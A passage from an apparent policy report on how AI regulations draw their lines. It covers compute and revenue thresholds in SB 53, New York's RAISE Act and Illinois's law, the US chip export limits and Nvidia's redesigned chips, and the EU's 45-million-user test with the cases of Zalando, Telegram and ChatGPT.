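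Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes his veto message, in which he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model and would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

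Both complaints also apply to SB 53, which still starts from 10^26 operations and doesn't take into account how a model is used. The biggest change was in how much the law requires. A company that must publish a framework has less reason to object to an imprecise threshold than one that might have to delay a release.

An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million, required independent audits from 2030, and allowed fines of up to $10 million. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators raised the threshold to $500 million, dropped the audits, and cut the maximum fine to $1 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justifies having two tiers by arguing that developers with more resources can carry stricter duties. That is a sensible reason for a revenue test, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should be $500 million instead of $100 million,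 since a developer with $300 million in revenue can surely afford to write a safety framework.

### New York moves to California's lines

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished its own law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client note from the law firm Wiley.

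The original version of New York's law measured what developers spent on computing. According to A&O Shearman's note *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a frontier model had to pass 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The law also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. In knowledge distillation, a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The duties applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing in total.

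The amendments replaced all of this with California's two tests. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the change as narrowing the group of developers with additional obligations, which is true of the upper tier. But removing the cost floor also brought some cheaper models into the lower one. Suppose 10^26 FLOP now costs $50 million:

| Developer or model | Original RAISE Act | Amended RAISE Act |
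|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $60 million in revenue and one model of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which cost $75 million | Not covered | Basic duties |
| Start-up with $60 million in revenue and one model of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which cost $150 million | Full duties | Basic duties |
| Large lab's distilled model, which cost $8 million | Covered | Not a frontier model |

The loss of the distillation clause may matter most. A lab can train an enormous model, keep it for internal use, and sell only small models derived from it. In California and New York, a large developer would still have to include the internal model in its framework and send summaries of the risks to the state, but it would not have to publish a transparency report for the small models the public uses. A start-up below the revenue threshold could do the same without publishing anything.

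New York kept some stricter rules. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must file a statement naming their main owners, renew it every two years, and share the cost of the state office that administers the law. They can be fined up to $3 million for a repeated violation. The law exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities, however much computing power the research uses.

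### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois adopted the same two tests in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the duty to publish a framework begins in January 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit of large frontier developers, also from January 2028. Connecticut uses the same two tests in a 2026 law that protects whistleblowers.

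The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the result. Under the Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, including with its own framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

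An audit is better than relying on a company's description of its own safety work, but only large frontier developers need an auditor. If a company wrongly reports 9 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10^26, the audit duty does not begin, so no auditor corrects the figure. French employers that declared 49 staff benefited from a similar gap.

Because the states use the same thresholds, developers gain little by moving between them. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. A company that moved from Albany to Texas would still be covered if it served New York customers.

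### Congress may replace the state laws

Congress has considered several competing proposals in 2026 but has not enacted any of them:

- In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would also require audits of leading labs every six months, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).
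- In July, Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, described H.R. 9925 as a possible first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI.
- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

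President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 favours voluntary cooperation with AI companies. Wilson Sonsini reported in July that the federal government had not challenged California's or New York's law, and thought Illinois's more vulnerable to a challenge because of its audits. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so its thresholds could lose their effect even if California does not amend the law.

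### Would a company stay just below the revenue line?

A company would rarely gain by holding down its revenue to avoid the full duties. Suppose the duties cost it $5 million a year and each extra dollar of revenue brings 20 cents of profit. Giving up $25 million in revenue would cost it just as much, so stopping at $500 million makes sense only if its revenue would otherwise be between $500 million and $525 million. A company that doubles its revenue every year grows through that range in less than a month.

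A company could not get below the revenue threshold by moving revenue into a sister company, because the law counts affiliates together. It could delay some December invoices until January to stay below the threshold for one more year. But investors and tax authorities also rely on its revenue figure, which limits how much it can delay, and a growing company would soon need to delay far more.

The conclusion might be different for a slow-growing business with revenue near $500 million, but few such businesses train models with more than 10^26 FLOP.

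### Would a company stay just below 10^26?

Avoidance is more plausible at the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies may have an incentive to keep models just below it, particularly since nobody has settled what to count. SB 53 counts the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but does not mention synthetic data or work that a developer repeats after a failed run.

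Suppose a model's final training path takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the repeated work another 8 × 10^24, and the synthetic data 6 × 10^24. The total is 1.04 × 10^26, but leaving out either of the smaller amounts puts the model below the threshold, so the developer could avoid a transparency report without changing the model.

Even a developer that already has one frontier model could benefit from keeping a new model below the threshold. Its existing duties would continue, but it would not have to publish a report for the new model.

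None of this shows that any company has kept its models below the computing threshold to avoid the law. In October 2025, outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, so those companies were willing to pass the threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins expected other major labs to pass it soon. DeepSeek's latest models were below it, but the company was already making capable reasoning models in January 2025, eight months before SB 53 became law.

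OpenAI's smaller models also show why low compute is weak evidence of avoidance. The company released o1-mini in 2024. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, it beat many leading models at mathematics and coding although it was almost certainly below 10^26. They cite a Microsoft paper, possibly mistaken, that put the model at about 100 billion parameters. By the usual formula, a model of that size would need some 167 trillion tokens of training to reach 10^26:

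10^26 ÷ (6 × 100 × 10^9) ≈ 1.67 × 10^14

That is about 11 times the 15 trillion tokens in the EU example. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding. These models gained much of their ability from reinforcement learning and from using extra computing power when answering questions.

A developer would work this way even if SB 53 did not exist, because it saves money. At $100 million per 10^26 FLOP, training with 3 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10^26 saves $90 million, 18 times the hypothetical $5 million compliance bill. A smaller model is usually cheaper to run as well, and that saving grows with every customer.

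Better evidence of avoidance would be a cluster of training runs just below 10^26 operations that didn't exist before the state laws. But outside estimates of training compute are too imprecise to show one, as they are at the EU's threshold. Internal plans would be stronger evidence, especially if they showed that a company had shortened a run after its lawyers mentioned the threshold. An employee might disclose such plans, but SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only safety staff at frontier developers, so they wouldn't protect employees of a company that had stayed below the threshold.

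### The lower tier will grow

Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. There may be fewer developers than models, since one large lab may release several a year. But as computing becomes cheaper, more of the developers will probably be small. They will enter the lower tier, where they have to publish basic facts and report incidents but cannot be fined under the statute.

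California expected its definitions to become outdated, so its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change them by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider how early developers can tell whether they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check it. Bommasani and colleagues had proposed much the same criteria.

The department can only advise, though. Legislators dropped a plan to let the attorney general adjust the law's scope by regulation, so each change needs a new law. Elected politicians therefore control whom the law binds, but they are likely to be slow to update it. Congress, for example, has left the threshold for cash reports at $10,000 for more than 50 years.

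Raising the compute threshold would keep the law focused on the leading companies, while lowering it would cover more of the efficient models that now fall below it. SB 53's preamble states that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks that require additional legislation.

### Regulating companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by regulating companies instead of models. In their sample wording, the law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and say legislators could count only spending on computing, or combine a spending test with a test of computing power.

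They argue that frontier companies change much more slowly than their models, so legislators would need to update the trigger less often. Some risks also have little to do with any single model. For example, a spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that check for safety. A regulator would also no longer have to decide when an update counts as a new model, because a covered company could report its discoveries at regular intervals.

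SB 53 already combines model-based and company-based regulation. A company comes under the law because of its model, but the framework then covers the company's security, governance and internal use of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such a mixture a sensible intermediate step.

The spending test would treat the four invented developers differently from SB 53 if their annual AI research budgets looked like this:

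| Developer | AI research spending | Covered at $1 billion? | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI lab | $6 billion | Yes | All |
| Research start-up | $1.5 billion | Yes | Basic duties, without fines |
| Electronics manufacturer | $700 million | No | None |
| University spin-off | $20 million | No | None |

Start-ups are the strongest argument for measuring spending. A start-up can raise billions and build a leading model while having almost nothing to sell, and its revenue is then a very poor guide to what it can do or afford. Because the spending test includes planned spending, it would also remove the delay in SB 53's revenue test.

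But the spin-off would remain exempt even if it built a small model that was unusually good at designing dangerous viruses. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach could miss dangerous models behind the frontier if such abilities became widespread. They reply that large companies would still need special oversight, because the newest risks would appear at those companies first. For everything else they recommend investing heavily in defences, and they admit that they don't have a very good answer. The objection is a serious one to making spending the only trigger, which Ball and Ramakrishnan do not favour.

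Foreign developers are another weak point. A company with subsidised computing and lower salaries might do for $600 million what costs an American rival more than $1 billion, and American regulators would struggle to check a private foreign company's research budget. This could matter, because Singer and Phillips-Robins report that American government testers found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack or manipulate into ignoring their safeguards than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. California's test missed DeepSeek's models too, because they were below 10^26 operations.

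### Could a company split its spending?

Under the sample wording, a company that spends $1.8 billion could split the spending between two subsidiaries at $900 million each, because the wording does not mention affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to existing legal remedies for this, such as the tests in banking and labour law for treating commonly controlled companies as one. They also expect such a split to be obvious, since only a handful of companies work at the frontier. Adding one sentence that copies SB 53's affiliate rule would solve most of the problem.

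It would not cover independent partners. Two companies with separate owners could each spend $700 million on a joint model without either passing $1 billion. New York's and Illinois's wording on groups acting in concert would help, but a regulator would have to prove that the companies were cooperating on one project and not simply trading with each other.

A company may find it easier to relabel its spending than to divide it. Suppose a developer spends $1.1 billion on research, including $150 million on engineers who improve the model and also fix problems for customers. If it calls all their work customer support, its research spending falls to $950 million. American companies can claim tax credits for some research, which gives them a reason to call the same work research, and a regulator could compare a company's tax filings with the figures it reports under the law. That check would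 work best if the law and the tax code defined research in the same way, but the sample wording covers only work whose "express or foreseeable aim" is an AI with broad, human-like abilities. A company could therefore claim the tax credit and still argue that the research was too narrow for the law to cover.

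## US export limits on AI chips: products redesigned to fit the line

American export controls on AI chips apply to the companies that make, sell and ship them, and affect users mainly by limiting what they can buy or rent. The controls provide the clearest record in AI of a company designing products around a computing threshold. A chip's specifications show how far below a limit it is, whereas economists had to infer bunching among French employers from statistics.

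US export limits apply to individual chips and are based mainly on a chip's speed, whereas the EU's and California's thresholds count all the operations used to train a model.

### Two tests, and a chip that failed one of them

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set the first limits in October 2022. The bureau, which is part of the US Commerce Department, required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip met both of these conditions:

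- a processing performance of 4,800 or more
- the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more

Processing performance is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its figure is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The second condition mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that must constantly share results. The bureau presumed that it would deny most applications, so Nvidia usually couldn't sell a chip that needed a licence.

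Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the processing performance of the A100 but a link speed of only 400 GB/s. The H800 was a similar version of the more powerful H100. Both chips exceeded the performance limit, but neither needed a licence, because their links were too slow to meet the second condition.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The bureau dropped the link test, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says Nvidia had designed its chips for China around. A performance of 4,800 was now enough to require a licence. Nvidia confirmed in a filing to investors that the new rule covered the A800, the H800 and a powerful gaming card, the RTX 4090.

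The bureau also added a test of performance density, which is a chip's processing performance divided by its area in square millimetres. Without this test, a buyer could have replaced one chip at 4,800 with three at 1,600. A data-centre chip with a performance of 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. A designer has to spread the same performance over more silicon to get below that density, which makes the chip more expensive.

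Some weaker data-centre chips fell into a lower tier. A seller could send these to China without a licence if it notified the bureau first and the bureau did not object within 25 days. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was also just outside this tier.

| Limit or chip | Processing performance | Link speed | Performance density | Effect on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2022 limit** | 4,800 or more | and 600 GB/s or more | Not tested | Licence |
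| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 6.0 | Licence from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 6.0 | No licence until the 2023 rule |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 19.4 | Licence from 2022 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 19.4 | No licence until the 2023 rule |
| **2023 limit, first route** | 4,800 or more | Not tested | Any | Licence |
| **2023 limit, second route** | 1,600 or more | Not tested | 5.92 or more | Licence |
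| **2023 lower tier, first route** | 2,400 to 4,800 | Not tested | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice |
| **2023 lower tier, second route** | 1,600 or more | Not tested | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 2.9 | Neither until April 2025 |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 19.4 | Licence |

The chip figures are commonly published specifications for Nvidia's large server models. The densities assume chip areas of 826 mm² for the A100 and A800 and 814 mm² for the others. The H20's performance was 32 points, or 1.3%, below 2,400, the level at which its density of 2.9 would have put it in the lower tier.

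### How long each limit lasted

Nvidia confirmed the A800 in early November 2022, about a month after the first rule. The government had told it in August that the A100 and H100 would need licences, which gave it more time to prepare. The second rule, announced in October 2023, took longer to design around. Fortune (2024) reported that by February 2024 Nvidia was shipping alternatives that needed no licence.

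Nvidia lost much of its Chinese business for a time under the second rule, even though it soon had a chip that fitted the rule. China had once provided as much as a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Its share was in the middle single digits in the quarter to January 2024, and Nvidia expected about the same for the next quarter, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* attributes the fall to the licensing rules. In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, about 12% of its data-centre revenue (Nvidia, 2025).

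### Why the redesigns were lawful

A seller needed a licence only if its chip had the listed characteristics. The seller's reasons for changing the design did not matter. Slowing down a chip to avoid needing a licence is not a crime, unlike splitting a cash deposit to avoid a report.

The wording of the 2022 rule did prevent an easier form of avoidance. It covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" fast links, so Nvidia could not ship an A100 slowed by a software setting that the buyer could reverse. For both speed tests, the bureau also used the highest figure in the manufacturer's manuals or brochures. A chip company that understated its product's speed would therefore have to understate it to customers too, whereas a French employer could declare 49 staff to the tax office without losing anything.

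Working out whether a product is covered is a fixed compliance cost, which can be high for a small exporter. One commenter on the 2022 rule warned that smaller businesses without specialist knowledge would either not know whether they were complying or refuse lawful sales out of caution. The Bureau of Industry and Security denied that only a handful of experts could understand the rule, but it simplified the performance calculation in 2023.

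### What the buyers lost

The A800 had the same processing performance as the A100 but a third less link speed. The resulting slowdown depended on how long the chips spent waiting for each other. If a training run on A100s spends 10% of its time waiting, and the waiting takes 1.5 times as long on A800s, the whole run takes 5% longer. The H100's links are 2.25 times as fast as the H800's, so a run that spends 10% of its time waiting on H100s would take 12.5% longer on H800s.

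These workloads are invented, and good engineering can reduce the loss further. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers arranged the work so that the chips could keep calculating while they exchanged data. Working around the slower links took skill and time, but the links did not prevent the company from training a strong model.

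The H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training, with about 15% of its processing performance. If chips average 40% of full speed, a developer needs about 3,200 H100s or 21,500 H20s to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 13 weeks. A developer using H20s also has to house, power and connect the extra chips.

The H20 was far better at running trained models than you would expect from its performance figure. When a model generates text, the chip often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating. The H20 could read about 4,000 GB/s from memory, compared with about 3,350 GB/s for the standard H100, and its links to other chips were as fast as the H100's. The 2023 limits did not cover memory bandwidth or link speed.

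### Did the thresholds fail?

This history can be read as showing that chip thresholds fail because companies design their products to fit them. The A800 is good evidence for this, since Nvidia gave up a feature that buyers could partly do without and kept the processing performance they wanted most. The bureau said it added the density test to prevent "technical workarounds".

The other reading is that the threshold was meant to allow sales of weaker chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted focused controls that would protect national security without impairing civilian trade. If it had wanted to stop all sales of AI chips, it would not have needed a performance limit, let alone a tier for which sellers only had to give notice. On this view, the H20 was a success, because a Chinese developer needed almost seven H20s to match the processing performance of one H100.

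Both readings are partly right, because the two redesigns had different effects. The A800 kept most of the capability that worried American officials. The H20 lost most of its value for training, which was the bureau's main concern in 2023, but remained very useful for running models.

A threshold like this therefore works best when it measures something buyers cannot easily do without. Link speed was a poor choice on its own, and processing performance was a better one until running models became more important. The line may still have been useful even though Nvidia could design a product just below it.

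### When licences mattered more than the limits

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now required a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The H20 was still below the 2023 limits, but the government had in effect made the redesigned chip a new threshold. The order also covered the MI308 chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, according to Nellis and Freifeld in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

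Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for excess H20 inventory and purchase commitments after demand for the chip fell. Designing a chip to fit one country's rule is risky because few customers elsewhere want it if the rule changes.

The government reversed its position in August 2025 and began to license H20 sales, and officials expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue. President Trump later said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is well within both limits, but the main data-centre chips of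 Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation are not.

As a condition of the licences, the Bureau of Industry and Security required an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it left the United States. Buyers had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. The chips also had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes.

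For months, these licences led to very few sales. In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported more licensed buyers but negligible deliveries. China was holding back imports, and the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise, cited by Technopolis News, thought Beijing would rather build up demand for its own chips. China admitted the first H200s in August, for ByteDance and Tencent. Each company was understood to have an American licence for up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

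Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them, and gave no reason (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia also left these sales out of its next quarterly forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

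Since April 2025, the 2023 limits have been a poor guide to what Nvidia could sell. Nvidia lost the right to sell the H20 freely even though the chip was below the limits, and it sold billions of dollars' worth of the H200, which was far above them. Individual licences are harder to design around than a published limit, but they make it harder for a company to know in advance which products it can sell.

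### Renting the chips abroad

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. A developer in Shanghai could send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download it. This regulatory arbitrage by the user required no redesigned chip.

Using the chips remotely was generally lawful because the controls applied to moving the hardware. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's client note, traces this position to an official opinion from 2009, which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014. By 2023 the bureau knew that Chinese companies were using data centres abroad. In a rule that year, it extended the licence requirement to many more countries, but it only asked for comments on whether cloud companies should have to check their customers.

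Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China, and that some of the training may have taken place abroad. It does not say what the signs are, so the report is weak evidence of how common renting chips abroad was. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, writes that the Singapore-based company Megaspeed is suspected of smuggling, which is a separate problem.

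The government moved to restrict renting on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. The same rule applies to companies from Macau and from countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia. Data centres that already provide this much computing have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

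The duty still falls on sellers and data centres, not on the company that rents the chips. That company has to identify itself, and every provider may refuse to serve it.

"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12,000,000, or about 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds together data centres that are linked, meaning that a network lets them share work and data as a single unit. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H200s from each of five data centres and stay below the threshold at every one. Together, those 3,500 chips could train a model with 10^25 FLOP in 13 weeks. But to use them all for a single training run, the developer would have to connect the sites, which would probably make them count as linked. Splitting the chips across sites would work better for separate jobs, such as small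 experiments or answering customers' questions.

The threshold could also affect small tenants, depending on whether officials count each tenant's computing separately. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as covering computing for Chinese companies generally, while Wiley refers to computing for "an entity". If officials add up all the Chinese tenants, eight start-ups with 100 H200s each would put a data centre over the threshold, although none of them comes close alone. The data centre might then turn away the smallest customers first, because they bring in the least money but require the same identity checks.

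The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. A large Chinese internet company could avoid the rule by renting chips for recommendations and also using them to train a general model. To detect this, the data centre would have to know what its customer was running, which is much harder to check than who the customer is.

The rule may also affect users with no connection to China, because it requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely routes for diversion to China. American companies are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting rules. A Brazilian hospital that wants its own AI server may therefore have to wait while the seller applies for a licence, whereas an American cloud company can install the same chips nearby without one and rent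 them to the hospital.

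## Europe's line of 45 million users: duties that depend on reach

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online content, places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. These duties bind the companies that run the services, so a shop that writes its adverts with a chatbot has none of them. A company learns how many users its service has only after launch, whereas a chip maker knows a chip's speed before selling it.

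### What changes at 45 million

The DSA also has a lower threshold based on the size of the firm. Small and micro firms, which have fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets, can skip some of the basic duties:

| Service | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Platform run by a small or micro firm | Let people report illegal content and give reasons for removing posts |
| Platform run by a larger firm | These duties, plus a complaints system, transparency reports and labelled advertising |
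| Very large platform or search engine | The duties for its type of service, plus risk assessments, yearly independent audits, a public archive of adverts and data for approved researchers |

A small firm loses its exemption if its service becomes very large, so a company with ten employees and 50 million users would have the full set of duties.

Companies must assess risks including illegal content and harm to minors, mental health, elections and public security. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide revenue, but enforcement is slow. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu as very large in May 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risk of illegal products, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Researchers' access to data has also started slowly. Germany's regulator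 had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and the applicants withdrew six.

A service that passes 45 million users takes on the extra duties only after the Commission designates it, and it then has four months to comply. Under the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the Commission must end the designation once the service has stayed below the threshold for a full year. A designated service therefore cannot escape the duties by dropping below 45 million for a few months.

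### Companies count their own users

According to the European Commission, platforms and search engines had to publish their first user figures by 17 February 2023 and must update them at least every six months. Each figure is a six-month average, so one busy month has a limited effect. The Commission can also ask a company for its numbers or use "any other available information", according to DSA Observatory's *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* (2026).

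*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) sets out the legal definitions of a user. A platform's users are people who ask it to host information or who see information that it hosts and disseminates. A search engine's users are people who submit a query and see indexed information in response. Neither definition requires an account or a purchase.

How to count users is open to dispute. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million logged-out visits. One person can make many visits, so adding the two figures would not give the number of users.

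The EU has no common method for settling such questions. The Commission did use one to calculate the yearly fees that very large services pay for their supervision. But according to the Court of Justice of the European Union, its lower court, the General Court, annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok. The General Court objected to the kind of legal act the Commission had used to adopt the method, not to the numbers the method gave.

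### Zalando: 83 million users or 30 million?

The German fashion retailer Zalando sells its own stock and also lets other sellers trade on its site. Only the second activity makes it an online platform under the DSA. The Commission counted all of the site's monthly users, more than 83 million. Zalando put the relevant number at about 30 million, based on the value of the other sellers' sales.

The General Court ruled for the Commission in September 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025) explains that Zalando could not tell which users had seen information from outside sellers. If Zalando and an outside seller both sold a dress, it appeared on one shared product page, and shoppers learned who was selling it only after choosing a size. The Commission could therefore treat every user as having seen outside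 sellers' information.

Sales are a poor guide to how many people see something. Zalando's figure was about 36% of its users. If 36% of the products on a site came from partners and each visitor looked at just two products at random, 59% of visitors would see at least one partner's product:

1 − (1 − 0.36)² ≈ 0.59

That is 49 million of Zalando's 83 million users, already above the threshold of 45 million. With five products each, the share would be 89%, or 74 million users.

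The ruling also puts platforms with poor records at a disadvantage, because a platform that doesn't know who saw what may have to count everyone as a user. New York's hiring law instead rewards employers for not finding out.

Zalando told Euronews (2025) that the lack of a common method led to an "incoherent, uneven application of the law". It appealed to the EU's highest court that November (Digital Policy Alert, *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*). The European Commission's list of very large services, updated in November 2026, shows 74.5 million users for Zalando's own retail business and 26.8 million for third-party content. Zalando remains on the list, although the lower figure is well under 45 million.

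### Telegram's figure just below the line

The messaging service Telegram reported more than 38 million EU users in 2023 and 41 million a year later. Silicon UK's *EU Eyes Telegram User Numbers As It Nears Regulatory Threshold* reported that the Commission was examining Telegram's figures. Telegram's next update did not give the number the DSA requires and said only that it had "significantly fewer" than 45 million. The Commission's Joint Research Centre then began making its own estimate, according to PhoneArena's *Telegram under scrutiny from EU officials about potentially lying about user count*.

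The campaign group Access Now had already accused several companies of understating their user numbers. Its *VLOPs or flops* put Telegram's EU users at at least 135 million in 2021, over three times what the company later declared.

The two figures may not measure the same thing, so the gap between them may be less damning than it looks. Private messages do not count towards the threshold. The European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) explains that the Commission designated WhatsApp because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting to a wide audience, and left private messaging out. Telegram could likewise have 135 million users of whom fewer than 45 million look at its public channels.

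Estimates can also cover a different area than a platform's declared figure. Access Now's *Mapping of Very Large Online Platforms (VLOPs)* (2023) lists Facebook's declared 255 million users alongside an estimate of more than 400 million. The estimate is for Europe, which includes many people outside the EU. Both figures are far above the threshold, so Facebook had no reason to hide users.

Telegram's failure to give a number after reporting 41 million users was still a good reason to investigate. In February 2025, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that Telegram was not designated, that Belgium supervised it, and that the Commission was watching platforms whose user numbers were growing (*Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, 2025). Telegram was still not on the Commission's list in November 2026. Its figure may have been right, or the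 Commission may have been unable to show that it was wrong.

The Commission overrules companies' user counts when it thinks it has the evidence. Pornhub declared 32 million users, but the Commission determined that it had more than 45 million. Pornhub's owner sued, and the case was still pending in July 2026. Brussels Signal's *Pornhub puts up stiff opposition to EC over size measurement* (2024) reports the owner's complaint that the Commission had ignored its data and explanations. The Commission's own count for Stripchat, another pornography site, was below 45 million, and it ended the site's designation in 2025.

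Some companies near the threshold declare user counts above it. The gaming platform Roblox declared 46.6 million users, and a count 3.5% lower would have kept it out of the top tier. This is weak evidence against bunching just below the threshold, because the Commission's list omits services that declared slightly fewer than 45 million users.

### ChatGPT passes the threshold

OpenAI publishes a figure for ChatGPT's search function but not for ChatGPT as a whole. Search became available in October 2024, and its use in the EU grew very quickly:

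| Six-month period | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First reported period | 11.2 million | Search Engine Land |
| To March 2025 | 41.3 million | Search Engine Land |
| To September 2025 | 120.4 million | Lorente and Gardhouse |
| To March 2026 | 159.1 million | European Commission |
| To September 2026 | 185.6 million | OpenAI |

OpenAI first reported more than 45 million users in October 2025. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine ten months later, on 31 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the company four months, until January 2027, to comply with the extra duties, so they do not apply yet. If a case against OpenAI took as long as the one against Temu, a fine would come in about August 2028.

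The delay was partly because the Commission had to decide what kind of service ChatGPT is. In April 2026 it was still assessing whether and how the DSA's top tier applied to ChatGPT (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). The Commission eventually called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it answers queries partly by searching the web.

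The EU could have classed ChatGPT as a platform, but that category fits a chatbot badly. Platforms are generally not liable for illegal posts they do not know about, because users wrote those posts. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers were also someone else's content.

### Can one part of a chatbot count separately?

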